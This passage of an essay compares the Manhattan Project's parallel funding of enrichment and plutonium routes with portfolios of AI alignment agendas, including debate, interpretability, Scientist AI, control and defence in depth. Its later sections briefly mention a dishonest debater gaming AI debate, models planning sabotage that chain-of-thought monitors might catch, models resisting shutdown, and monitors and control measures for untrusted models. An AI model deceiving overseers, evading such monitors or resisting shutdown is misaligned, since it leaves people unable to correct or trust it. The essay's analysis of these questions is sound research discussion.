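| Gaseous diffusion (K-25) | No adequate barrier as late as summer 1944 | Crash barrier programme, shortened cascade | $512 million | Partly enriched feed for Y-12 from early 1945 |
| Thermal diffusion (S-50) | No place in the programme until 1944 | Copies of the Navy's plant, with K-25's steam | $16 million | Slightly enriched feed for the other plants |
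| Graphite piles (Hanford) | Xenon shutdown, September 1944 | Extra fuel tubes | $390 million | Plutonium for the July test and the Nagasaki bomb |
| Heavy water | Full output in Canada only in December 1944 | No need, because graphite worked | $27 million | A reserve moderator, hardly used |

These figures leave out some shared costs. Oak Ridge's headquarters and central utilities cost another $156 million, and Clinton Laboratories, which ran the X-10 pile, cost $27 million. The list adds up to about $1.9 billion, less than Gosling's $2.2 billion for the whole project, probably because the two totals cover different items or dates.

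In 1942, Warren Lewis's review committee estimated that a full gaseous diffusion plant would cost about $150 million and the piles about $100 million. K-25 ended up costing more than three times its estimate and Hanford almost four times. Y-12 was especially expensive to run. Its operations cost $177 million, compared with $54 million at K-25, according to the official figures in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). In the spring of 1945 it needed almost 22,000 workers.

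The three uranium plants together cost about $1 billion, more than half of the listed total. Los Alamos cost $74 million, or 4 percent, which covered work on every bomb design.

The heavy-water programme was a hedge in the narrowest sense, since the project paid for it in case graphite turned out to be a bad moderator. The American government arranged for a fertiliser works at Trail, in British Columbia, to make heavy water and bought all of it. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) dates the first deliveries to 16 June 1943, at 35 pounds a month, and full production of 1,000 pounds a month to December 1944. Three American plants, in West Virginia, Indiana and Alabama, came after Trail. Fermi's graphite pile had succeeded six months before the first delivery, but nobody had yet run a pile at production scale. If graphite had failed at Hanford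 in September 1944, the reserve supply would still have been well short of its full rate. The programme cost little, but its heavy water might have come too late to matter.

### Would one route have been enough?

After three years, usable uranium and plutonium bombs were ready within days of each other. The Hiroshima bomb of 6 August 1945 used uranium. The Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July and the Nagasaki bomb of 9 August used plutonium. On 24 July Secretary Stimson told President Truman that the uranium bomb might be ready as early as 1 August and would certainly be ready by the 10th, and that the plutonium bomb would be available by the 6th.

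With hindsight, plutonium alone would have been enough. Hanford's piles ran on natural uranium and did not depend on any enrichment plant. If the project had never built Y-12, K-25 or S-50, it would still have had a plutonium bomb in August 1945, and perhaps earlier, since more engineers and materials would have been available. But nobody could have known that in the summer of 1944. A plutonium-only programme would then have had no usable bomb design and would have depended entirely on implosion, which Gosling describes as a long shot at the time. The design was still so uncertain in 1945 that Groves reluctantly agreed to use scarce plutonium on a test.

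A uranium-only programme would also have delivered a bomb in August, but only one, and only if it had all three enrichment plants. *The atomic bomb* (2026) puts the available enriched uranium at about 64 kilograms and explains that the gun-type bomb went into combat untested because there was no more uranium for a test. Gosling says its designers were confident enough to see no need for one. Both may be true. Groves's timetable allowed for only one or two further uranium bombs by the end of the year.

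We can only guess whether any one enrichment plant could have produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb on its own, but the output figures help. According to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, which includes a history of electromagnetic separation, Y-12 made about 6 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a month between January and June 1945, with some help from K-25. At that rate, the bomb's 64 kilograms would have taken nearly eleven months, so Y-12 would very probably have missed August without feed from the other plants. Spending K-25's money and labour on more racetracks might not have helped, because the racetracks were already short of electronic tubes, generators and skilled workers. Lawrence, however, argued in 1944 that expanding Y-12 was the only possible way to a bomb by 1945.

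K-25 alone would have been even later. It was built without the upper cascade needed to reach bomb grade, and its barrier arrived only in the last winter of the war. S-50 could not have made bomb material at all. This strongly supports Lenfle's judgment that combining the routes saved the uranium bomb, but it doesn't show that the project needed the uranium bomb to have a weapon by August.

For about a billion dollars, the uranium plants gave the project one extra bomb and a fallback during the year in which implosion might have failed. Los Alamos had also kept a small group working on implosion when the gun design looked certain to work, at a fraction of that cost. That group may have been the project's most valuable hedge, because without its early work there would probably have been no plutonium bomb in 1945.

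The value of the hedge also depends on the date at which one judges it. In 1942 Conant justified the expense by the danger that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity. Had Japan surrendered in June, none of the routes would have yielded a bomb in time. In early 1945 many in Washington expected the Pacific war to last until the summer of 1946, and Groves proposed another gaseous diffusion plant and a fourth Beta racetrack, to be ready by February 1946. In a war that long, K-25's cheap output might have mattered more than Hanford's.

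### The German programme

Germany began work on uranium in 1939. According to notes to Gosling's history, its programme did not get past the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942. American leaders had little reliable intelligence on this until late in the war, when a mission code-named Alsos examined captured records and sites. For most of the time that they were paying for several routes, Germany had largely dropped out of the race.

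One familiar explanation for Germany's failure to build a working pile is a mistaken measurement. In 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite, probably an impure sample, and found that it absorbed too many neutrons to serve as a moderator. German scientists relied instead on heavy water from occupied Norway, and Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked the plant there in 1943. If the measurement was decisive, Germany lost its best chance of a pile by abandoning graphite too early and relying on a single vulnerable source of heavy water. The Americans chose graphite but also paid for heavy water.

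Other historians doubt that the measurement mattered so much. They argue that the German Army's scientists knew purer graphite might work but preferred heavy water because it looked cheaper. Wellerstein's argument makes the choice of moderator less important still. He writes that Germany's scientific understanding was not too far behind, but that it never came close to turning that understanding into an industrial programme, and that this mattered more than any particular error in physics. Even with perfect graphite, Germany would have needed industrial plants like Hanford, and plants for making fissile material took about 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money.

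Historians also disagree about how much uranium-235 Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist on the project, thought a bomb would require. When he heard about Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, as a prisoner in England, he doubted that the bomb was nuclear because he could not imagine the Americans obtaining two tons of uranium-235. Hans Bethe took this as evidence that Heisenberg had never worked on a weapon. But *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) collects evidence against this view. Otto Hahn reminded Heisenberg that he used to speak of 50 kilograms, and the inventor Manfred von Ardenne remembered him mentioning only a few kilograms in about 1942. On 14 August Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a correct theory of the bomb. If he did believe during the war that a bomb needed tons, that alone would explain why no one in Germany proposed a factory. Groves built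 the American factories even though the Chicago physicists were uncertain by a factor of ten about the amount needed.

Germany also pursued more than one route, dividing work on heavy-water piles and centrifuge enrichment among several institutions. *SWU for You and Me* (2009), a history of enrichment, cites a Manhattan Project document stating that German centrifuges were making 50 grams a day of 15 percent enriched uranium by 1945. The figure is doubtful, and even at that rate a year's output would have contained less than 3 kilograms of uranium-235. Comparing Germany with the United States is a poor test of parallel funding, because both countries tried more than one method and differed mainly in the scale of the effort, the priority their governments gave it, and the industry available.

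The Manhattan Project is also a single case, and people study it because it succeeded. Historians write less about parallel programmes that spent their money and produced nothing. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, cites many cases, from Edison's lamp filaments to fighter aircraft, but concedes that there is no systematic evidence of how widely organisations use the strategy, let alone how often it works. Scherer also quotes two economists, Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, who wrote in 1960 that the method behind the first bomb's material had at first looked "among the least promising", without saying which method they meant. The description fits electromagnetic separation, which most physicists doubted in 1941. But the bomb's uranium had passed through three plants, which makes it harder to credit a single method, and Scherer points out that the rankings of the methods changed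 several times between 1940 and 1943.

### After the war

The plants that mattered most in 1945 did not last. By the middle of that year K-25 had shown that gaseous diffusion could produce uranium-235 more cheaply, and soon after the war the government declared the electromagnetic plant obsolete and began to shut most of it down. Lewis's engineers had been right to favor gaseous diffusion for a factory that would run for years, but Conant, who wanted early output, had been right that the electromagnetic method would help produce a bomb in 1945.

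The centrifuge, by contrast, proved to be the best of the enrichment methods, but only after the war. Westinghouse could not keep its model running in 1942, and the Military Policy Committee dropped the method. Its reasons were sound for a project with less than three years to run, and nothing that happened before August 1945 suggests that the decision was wrong. Engineers kept working on the centrifuge after the war, among them Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who developed a far more reliable machine while a prisoner in the Soviet Union. Scherer notes that the centrifuge became the preferred method of low-income countries seeking to enrich uranium. It has also displaced gaseous diffusion in commercial enrichment, because it uses a small fraction of the electricity.

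## When does funding several routes beat choosing one?

Economists began to study this question in general terms in the 1950s, and the atomic bomb was one of their standard examples. Much of the early work came from the RAND Corporation, which studied weapons development for the US Air Force. *Military Research and Development Policies* (Klein, Meckling and Mesthene, 1958) examined the histories of many postwar fighters and bombers and most postwar engines to find which policies had produced good weapons. Lenfle writes that RAND's economists criticised the Air Force for trying to specify a whole weapon system before development began. They wanted it to start several designs and drop the weaker ones as estimates improved.

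There was good reason to distrust early estimates. Klein's *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962) describes six fighter projects. Four ended up with a different engine from the one planned, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Only one plane had the technology and role its planners intended.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modeled parallel projects mathematically and used the bomb project as an illustration. He thought the case for them was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody could tell which option was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

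Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, later studied this choice in real projects and computer simulations. They define a parallel strategy, in a passage Lenfle quotes, as pursuing two or more approaches to one task "when successful completion of any one would satisfy the task requirements". In parallel funding, a funder pays for research on several such approaches at once, while in series funding it backs the route that looks best and starts another only if the first disappoints.

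### Nelson's fighter aircraft

In a 1961 article, Nelson worked through a simple case, which Scherer sets out in full. The Air Force wants one new fighter and has several possible designs. Building and flying a prototype of any design costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. Finishing a good design then takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 0.4 chance of being good.

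With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90. The expected time in months is 20 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 50) = 58.

With two prototypes at once, the Air Force is left with a poor design only if both turn out poor, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected cost is 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = $88 million, and the expected time is 20 + (0.64 × 20) + (0.36 × 50) = 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million in later development, so two paths are cheaper than one on average. They are also faster on average.

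A third prototype also costs $10 million but saves only $7.2 million of later development, because the first two have probably already produced a good design. It cuts the expected time by another 4.3 months. Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs $1 million, and at that price three paths are best.

| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month |
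|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

The best number of paths depends on the value of saving a month. Three paths beat two when a month saved is worth more than about $650,000, and a fourth is worth adding only above about $2.2 million. Conant, who feared in 1942 that a three-month delay could be fatal, valued time far more highly than Nelson did.

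In Nelson's example, the Air Force also stops work on all but one design after the prototype tests. Finishing both of two designs would raise the expected cost from $88 million to $180 million, and the first plane would be ready no sooner. The Manhattan Project came closer to this more expensive approach when it skipped most of the pilot plants that would have served as prototypes.

### Trying one design after another

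Scherer pointed out that Nelson had compared building several prototypes at once only with building a single one, and had left out building them in series. In Scherer's version, the Air Force builds one prototype and develops it if it is good. If it is poor, the Air Force drops it and builds a second, and then a third if the second is also poor. It develops the third whatever the test shows.

Under the series plan, the Air Force always pays for the first prototype, has a 0.6 chance of needing a second and a 0.36 chance of needing a third, so prototypes cost $19.6 million on average. The chance that all three designs are poor is 0.216, so the expected cost of the remaining development is (0.784 × 50) + (0.216 × 100) = $60.8 million. The expected total is $80.4 million, less than for any of the parallel strategies, but the expected time is 65.7 months, longer than for any of them. Compared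 with building two prototypes at once, the series plan saves $7.6 million but takes about 15 months longer, so it is the better of the two only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

Scherer also thought that a fixed price for delay overlooked the stream of benefits that research projects generally produce once finished. A slower project loses the benefits it would have produced in the meantime. The more valuable the result is for each month it is in use, the more routes are worth running at once.

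A funder can also mix the two strategies. In a 1966 paper, Scherer looked for the cheapest way to reach a 95 percent chance of at least one success over six periods, using projects that each had a 5 percent chance. The best plan was to start 6 projects in the first period and then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the next five, stopping as soon as one succeeded. The early batches are smaller because an early success makes the later ones unnecessary. When projects have different odds, the most promising ones should go first.

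His 2011 calculations assumed much longer odds, similar to those in early drug discovery. Each trial cost $1,000 and had a 1 percent chance of success, and in one example a success was worth $25,000 a year. A funder who had to run every trial in the first year did best with 108, which gave a 66 percent chance of at least one success. A funder who could spread trials over four years did best by planning 66 a year, which raised the chance to 93 percent but nearly doubled the expected development time, from 1 year to 1.92. Most of the gain in profit came from adding a second year, and a third and fourth added little.

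### The chance that at least one route works

In Nelson's example the Air Force always gets a plane in the end, but a route to bomb material could fail outright, as can a line of scientific research. If each of *n* routes has a chance *p* of success, and the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

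1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For five routes with a 30 percent chance each, this gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent.

Now suppose that all five routes depend on one assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is false, every route fails. If it is true, each route has a 60 percent chance of success, independently of the others. Each route still has a 30 percent chance overall, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. But if *s* is the chance that the assumption is true and *r* is each route's chance when it is, the chance of at least one success becomes

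*s* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*].

With these numbers, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5), or just over 49 percent. A shared-cause failure occurs when several routes fail together because they rest on the same false assumption.

| Routes funded | Independent failures | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 46.8% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 48.7% |
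| 5 | 83.2% | 49.5% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 49.8% |

Adding more such routes can never raise the chance of success above 50 percent. A sixth route of the same kind adds about 0.3 points. An unrelated route with only a 10 percent chance of success adds about 5, because it can succeed when the assumption is false. Even an unrelated route with a 1 percent chance would add more than the sixth. Kidd's case for funding alignment agendas with different failure modes uses the same arithmetic.

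The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difficulty. A funder who judges each route separately sees the same 30 percent in both columns and cannot tell an 83 percent portfolio from a 49 percent one. The funder has to ask what the routes have in common. If three of the five routes depend on one assumption and the other two depend on an unrelated one, also with a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance of at least one success rises from 49 to 69 percent.

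Scherer warned that his results assumed independent trials, and that a single organisation running several may favour the same broad technical approach in all of them. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, studied the problem for rival researchers and measured the similarity of two projects by the correlation between their outcomes. By their formula, two projects with a 30 percent chance each give a 51 percent chance of at least one success if they are uncorrelated, about 40 percent if the correlation is 0.5, and 30 percent if they always succeed or fail together.

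Dasgupta and Maskin argued that competition leads academics to "work on projects which are far too similar". A researcher who takes an unusual approach makes it more likely that one project will succeed when the rest fail. Society benefits from that, but the researcher is rewarded mainly for winning, not for adding variety. Their model has only two identical rivals and does not measure the size of the effect. Still, it gives a reason to expect that a funder who backs the proposals researchers send in will support a less varied set of routes than one who looks for differences.

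They also noted that sometimes only one approach to a problem is right and nobody knows which. The failure of one route then makes the others more likely to succeed, so parallel funding works better than it would if the routes were independent. If exactly one of five equally likely routes is right, funding all five guarantees success, whereas with five independent routes that each have a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent.

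### Six conditions

Taken together, the models and the evidence from weapons projects suggest that parallel funding beats choosing one route when:

- any one success is enough;
- the routes do not share a cause of failure;
- early work is cheap and shows which routes are worth continuing;
- the people in charge can recognise success;
- delay is costly;
- there is enough money, and enough skilled people, to spend some on routes that will fail.

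Funding every route is not a hedge if the goal needs all of them to work. Five necessary components with a 30 percent chance each succeed together about 0.2 percent of the time. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge became less of a hedge for one another once Groves linked them, since a failure at the last plant would have stopped the uranium bomb. By contrast, Scherer found that the case for parallel work grows stronger when a second success has value of its own, as when two new products suit different customers.

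Klein thought the cost of early information was crucial. If a system costs $100 million to develop and nobody learns anything useful until the money is spent, a decision maker can only pick the option with the best initial estimate. If $15 or $20 million is enough to narrow the uncertainty, it makes sense to start several and eliminate them one by one. Klein found that testing a preliminary model of a jet engine, for perhaps $5 to $15 million, allowed much better predictions than a design study. By the time a third to a half of the development money had been spent, it was usually fairly clear which engines would be good. In most of the eight missile programmes that RAND examined, errors in predicted completion dates fell steadily as development went on, although in one the early predictions got worse.

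Scherer, commenting on Klein's paper, doubted that all kinds of uncertainty fall so early. In his group's data, developers learned early whether a new weapon was technically feasible and roughly how it would perform, but they usually learned how reliable it was, what it would cost to operate and how useful it would be only late in the project. A prototype is therefore a better basis for dropping a design that cannot work than for dropping one that will work badly in service. Klein replied that Scherer was underestimating how little anyone knew at the start, and that the expert reports he had read mostly told decision makers to wait until development was further along. They were partly arguing about what counts as development, and neither had the data to settle it.

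The cost of hedging also depends on the stage at which a funder does it. Glennan wrote in *Policies for Military Research and Development* in the mid-1960s that the Air Force had hedged in the 1950s by developing a variety of complete weapon systems, and that the cost of doing so "now seems prohibitive". He recommended hedging at the preceding stage, when engineers build and test experimental parts that could later go into several different weapons.

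The models assume that test results are always correct, which makes it easy to take recognising success for granted. Suppose that five independent routes each have a 30 percent chance of working and that the funder can use only one of them in the end. If nobody can tell which ones work, the funder has to choose at random and has a 30 percent chance of choosing a working route, the same as if there had been only one. A test that passes every working route, but also three in ten of those that don't work, raises the chance to 57 percent, compared with 83 percent for a perfect test. Adding more routes can never raise it above 59 percent with the imperfect test, so beyond a certain point improving the test helps more than adding another route.

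The management researchers Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, advise managers who run several candidate projects to set a performance hurdle for the winner in advance. They also recommend that the winner share the gains with the losers, because nobody could have known who would win. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* compares parallel trials with trial and error in simulated projects. Trial and error did better than running several projects and keeping the best when important influences were unknown at the start and the team could not test its work in realistic conditions. In such cases, the best number of parallel trials could even fall as projects became more complex, because each trial revealed less about how the result would perform in use. The bomb project did not have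 this difficulty with its materials, because chemists and physicists could measure how many grams a plant had made and how pure they were.

Parallel routes use up scarce top technical talent and decision makers' attention as well as money, as Scherer notes in his comment on Klein. He had seen projects stall because their managers had too many alternatives to evaluate. The loss from dividing a team depends on what half of it can do. Suppose a whole team working on one route has a 60 percent chance of success. Splitting it between two independent routes lowers the overall chance to 51 percent if each half has a 30 percent chance, but raises it to 64 percent if each half has a 40 percent chance. The break-even point is about 37 percent for each half. Parallel work therefore makes sense where extra people on one route would add less and less. Dasgupta and Maskin make an exception to their own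 case for diversity where a larger effort is disproportionately more productive.

Even with plenty of money, the gain from each further route shrinks. If each route independently has a 30 percent chance of working, the second adds 21 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds, the third about 15, the fourth 10 and the fifth 7. According to Lenfle, RAND's researchers concluded that the value of more trials fell off quickly after three or four. That rule of thumb applies to projects with fairly good odds. Scherer's drug example needed more than a hundred trials because each had a very low chance of success.

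### When to wait

Funding projects in series is better when delay matters little and the funder would rather save money, or when lessons from a failed project can improve the next one. Teams that start together cannot use each other's final results. Scherer found that such learning strengthened the case for series funding, although parallel teams can gain something similar by exchanging ideas as they work. He observed that small university projects usually run in series, while problems whose solution would be very valuable tend to attract several investigators at once.

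Sometimes it is better to postpone all the routes and do more basic research. In a footnote that Lenfle quotes, Nelson wrote that if time is not of major importance, "more background research should be undertaken" before development starts. Suppose that the five routes that depend on the shared assumption cost $10 million each, and that a $5 million experiment can settle beforehand whether the assumption is true. Half the time it is false, and the funder stops after spending $5 million. The expected cost falls from $50 million to $30 million, and the chance of success stays at 49 percent. The experiment is worth doing first unless the delay costs more than $20 million. If the assumption is false, the funder also has $45 million left to spend on a route that does not need it.

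However, background research cannot always answer the question. Klein's example was the jet engine compressor. Engineers knew the fundamental equations of aerodynamics, which in theory were enough to predict how any design would perform. In practice, they could predict performance only very roughly and usually needed a great deal of experimental work to find a good design.

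## Are alignment agendas rival routes to one result?

Abernathy and Rosenbloom's definition of a parallel strategy requires that any one success be enough, as it was for bomb material. To meet that test, an alignment agenda would have to make a powerful AI system safe without help from the others, so the comparison with the bomb depends on what each agenda would deliver.

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* sorts one year's work into about 70 agendas. Its compilers spent about two hours on each, so their staffing estimates are rough, but the staffing is clearly uneven. They estimate that more than 500 full-time workers are improving models' behaviour step by step through training, 100 to 200 are reverse-engineering how models compute their answers, and 1 to 10 are working on Scientist AI, a design for a system that pursues no goals.

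### What each agenda would deliver

Companies build chatbots in stages. In pretraining, a model gains most of its abilities by learning to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and finally train it on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes such answers more likely. In a variant called RLAIF, an AI evaluator replaces some or all of the human raters and judges answers against a written "constitution". Anthropic trains its Claude models on such a document, and in 2026 its *Alignment Science Blog* included work on how well safety training carries over to new situations.

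If this line of work succeeded, developers would have a model that did what its evaluators judged best. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post, argues that more capable models have become better aligned on several measures, including how closely they follow their written specifications, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The method stops working once evaluators can no longer judge the model's outputs. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of a statement that human raters would want to reward only if it is true, but cannot tell whether it is.

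Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supply the missing judgement. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and training rewards the winner. This works if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. A dishonest debater can get round it by breaking an easy problem into many hard pieces, so that the opponent cannot tell which piece contains the flaw. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a theoretical remedy from their team at Google DeepMind. The opponent gives a probability for each piece instead of finding the flawed one. The dishonest debater must then identify an unreasonable probability, but cannot do so because it is no better at assessing the pieces than its opponent.

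In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from labels produced by a less capable supervisor, including the incorrect ones. Dung and Mai describe experiments by Burns and colleagues in which the stronger model outperformed its supervisor on some tasks but not all.

Either method would give developers a sound training signal for models more capable than their overseers. Developers would still have to train the models with it, and what the models learned would have to carry over outside training. The *Shallow Review*'s entry on debate likewise lists help for human supervisors, explanations that match the model's real reasoning, and tests that provoke hidden failures as necessary but probably not sufficient.

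Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. The most ambitious want to reverse-engineer the whole mechanism, which would let developers predict how a model will act in new situations and safely change its goals. Google DeepMind's team has moved towards a more modest goal. It used to concentrate on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate concepts. Shah and Farquhar report mostly negative results when the team applied them to practical tasks. The team now works on tools such as probes, small classifiers that act as detectors by reading a model's internal activity, and has helped build them into Gemini's defences against misuse.

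Theorists want to know what an aligned system would be before anyone builds one. Agent foundations researchers look for mathematical definitions of agency and goals, and for results showing that some designs cannot be safe. UK AISI funds work on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety process would succeed given enough good data, training time and network capacity. Theorems of this sort already exist for debate. Engineers would still have to build an AI system that satisfied a theorem's assumptions.

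Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes to avoid much of the problem with a Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions, with a stated degree of uncertainty, but would not act in the world or pursue goals. One part would form theories and another would derive answers from them. Dung and Mai think that a system without agency would have no reason to pretend to be aligned. But they also think that agency might emerge anyway in a sufficiently capable system, and that a chatbot that only answers questions might still manipulate people into giving it tools.

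The table applies Abernathy and Rosenbloom's test. Control, in the last row, aims to get useful work out of AI systems while assuming that they are misaligned and are trying to get around the safeguards.

| Agenda | What developers would have if it succeeded | Would that be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and written principles | A model that behaves as its evaluators think best | Only while evaluators can judge its work |
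| Debate, weak-to-strong training | A sound training signal for models that surpass their overseers | No, because good behaviour must also carry over to new situations |
| Interpretability | A detector of hidden problems, or at best a way to edit a model's goals | Not as a detector; possibly, if full reverse engineering worked |
| Theory | Definitions, proofs and known limits | No, because someone must build a system that meets them |
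| Scientist AI | A capable system without goals of its own | Yes, if it stayed that way and developers used it in place of agents |
| Control | Useful work from models that nobody trusts | Only while the safeguards outmatch the model |

Whether the agendas are rival routes depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be. According to the *Shallow Review*, step-by-step training assumes, among other things, that AI progress is fairly smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. If all of its assumptions hold, feedback training may be enough and the other agendas are insurance. The *Shallow Review* also labels many agendas by the level of difficulty they are meant for, and lists debate, reverse engineering and control as work for the worst case. In that respect the field resembles the bomb project in 1942, except that in the worst case most of these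 agendas would still supply only part of a solution.

### Substitutes, components and checks

Two agendas are substitutes if either would solve the alignment problem, and components if each solves part of it. One is a check on the other if it detects the other's failures.

Scientist AI is a substitute for well-trained agents. It would be a different kind of system, trained in a different way, which makes it the field's closest parallel to plutonium as an alternative to uranium. But Dung and Mai expect such a system to be much less capable, for the foreseeable future, than one trained in the usual way, so developers would have strong reasons to pass it over even if it were safe. They call what developers give up to make a system safe, including performance, a safety tax. Plutonium had no such disadvantage, because the Army would have accepted either metal.

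Alignment agendas are more likely to be substitutes if they belong to the same family. Debate and weak-to-strong training both make up for judgement that human raters lack, so a developer with one that worked well could probably do without the other, much as DuPont needed only one coolant for the Hanford reactors.

A constitution and a method of training models to follow it are components of one approach. The document changes nothing until developers train a model on it, and the training needs a standard to work towards. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* suggests that much of the field consists of such components. Its compilers took a list of a dozen core problems from the researcher known as davidad and guessed which ones each agenda would help with if it succeeded. They matched 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and six to the tendency of goal-directed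 systems to resist correction. They matched no agenda to more than five problems. The list reflects one school's view of the problem, and a different list would give different counts.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement published in July 2026, has the same structure without relying on that list. It divides research into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them, and it divides building into specification, design and verification. Specification and verification both have to succeed, so funding one is not a hedge against the other failing.

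Monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, is a check on whether training has worked. Many researchers had dismissed it because the written reasoning often does not reflect how a model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar reply that this happens mostly on easy tasks. When a model cannot do a task without writing out its reasoning, such as planning complicated sabotage, the relevant steps have to appear in the text. If a monitor raises an alarm, developers know that training has failed. They can hold the model back, but they still need to find another way to make a safe one.

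The same agenda can take different roles. A probe that reads a model's internal activity is a check, but researchers can also use what they find there to alter the model's behaviour. Bengio's group has suggested that Scientist AI, otherwise a substitute for ordinary agents, could serve as a check by vetting their actions. It would then need to judge proposed actions well, which is much easier than replacing the agents.

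### Keeping the best or using them all

People who say alignment needs a portfolio may mean either of two strategies. One is to research many approaches and keep whichever works best, as the planners of May 1942 intended with their four methods. The other is defence in depth, in which developers deploy several safeguards at once so that one can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai contrast defence in depth with the "unitary model" of seeking a single, extremely dependable technique. In their example, one technique that fails 1 percent of the time leaves a 1 percent chance of disaster, while ten used together that each fail 10 percent of the time leave a chance of one in ten billion, provided the failures are unrelated.

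A funder who wants to keep only the best method needs one success and a way of recognising it, whereas a developer who wants to stack safeguards needs several successes that work together in one system. The developer must also pay for all of them for as long as the system runs. Five independent agendas with a 30 percent chance of success each, the example from the previous section, give an 83 percent chance of at least one working method, but only a 47 percent chance of at least two and a 16 percent chance of at least three. A funder would need ten such agendas to be about 85 percent sure of having at least two working layers. A portfolio large enough to find one good method may therefore be much too small to supply defence in depth.

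The leading AI companies' published plans mostly rely on defence in depth. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) combines amplified oversight, the company's name for debate and similar methods, with training designed to make good behaviour hold up in new situations. Together these "could be a sufficient solution in principle", but the company expects some gaps to remain in practice. It would therefore also treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting its access, logging its actions, and having a monitor that uses little compute pass the most suspicious cases to a more capable one.

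Google DeepMind also takes a portfolio approach to research. It dropped a weaker option, for example, when it moved most of its interpretability work away from sparse autoencoders. If future models stop reasoning in readable text, Shah and Farquhar expect to fall back on control, and they have published a roadmap for it. They also say the team used to favour conceptual methods that might scale to superintelligence, and avoided working on Gemini's current problems. It now works with the Gemini teams to put methods into production, partly because it thinks today's models may be similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for progress to carry over.

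Anthropic's plans have moved in a similar direction. In 2023 it described a portfolio of research, writing that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well and that it was pursuing "a variety of research directions", including scaling supervision and interpretability. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, instead describes one main method with checks around it. The company trains models on its constitution, grades them against it automatically, uses interpretability as evidence in its assessments, and tests its safety arguments on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. It had done less of that testing than it intended. A separate review of its training data found nothing that existing checks had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. It has since retired the alignment goal in its current form while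 it considers what to aim for instead.

OpenAI is harder to place, because the *Shallow Review* records its public alignment agenda as "None". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Google DeepMind contrasts its own approach with OpenAI's focus on automating alignment research. Such automation would speed up work on the other routes rather than really being a separate route, and it depends on being able to trust the AI systems doing the research.

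In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing internal use of a new long-running model after a series of incidents of unwanted behaviour. It rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth, with better alignment training as one layer, new tests based on the incidents, and monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI promised to work on alignment and monitoring together, build defensive systems, and seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop. It speaks of a research portfolio only when discussing outside research, as when it explained its grant to the Alignment Project.

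In all three companies the layers surround a model made in the usual way, which is closer to good safety engineering at Hanford than to building Oak Ridge as well. Dung and Mai want some true alternatives in reserve. For example, they think that if models began to resist being shut down, it would be a great advantage to have a training method ready that makes such resistance less likely. They suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed than companies to develop costly alternatives such as Scientist AI, because such projects face less pressure to keep up with competitors.

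### What one method can pass to another

Groves could feed the output of one uranium plant into the next because they all made the same product. Most alignment methods also share a product, in a loose sense, because they act on the same model. Developers can pretrain it, train it on feedback, adjust its internal representation of a concept such as honesty, and then run monitors over its output. Dung and Mai judge that RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and interpretability-based adjustments are largely compatible and easy to add to today's process.

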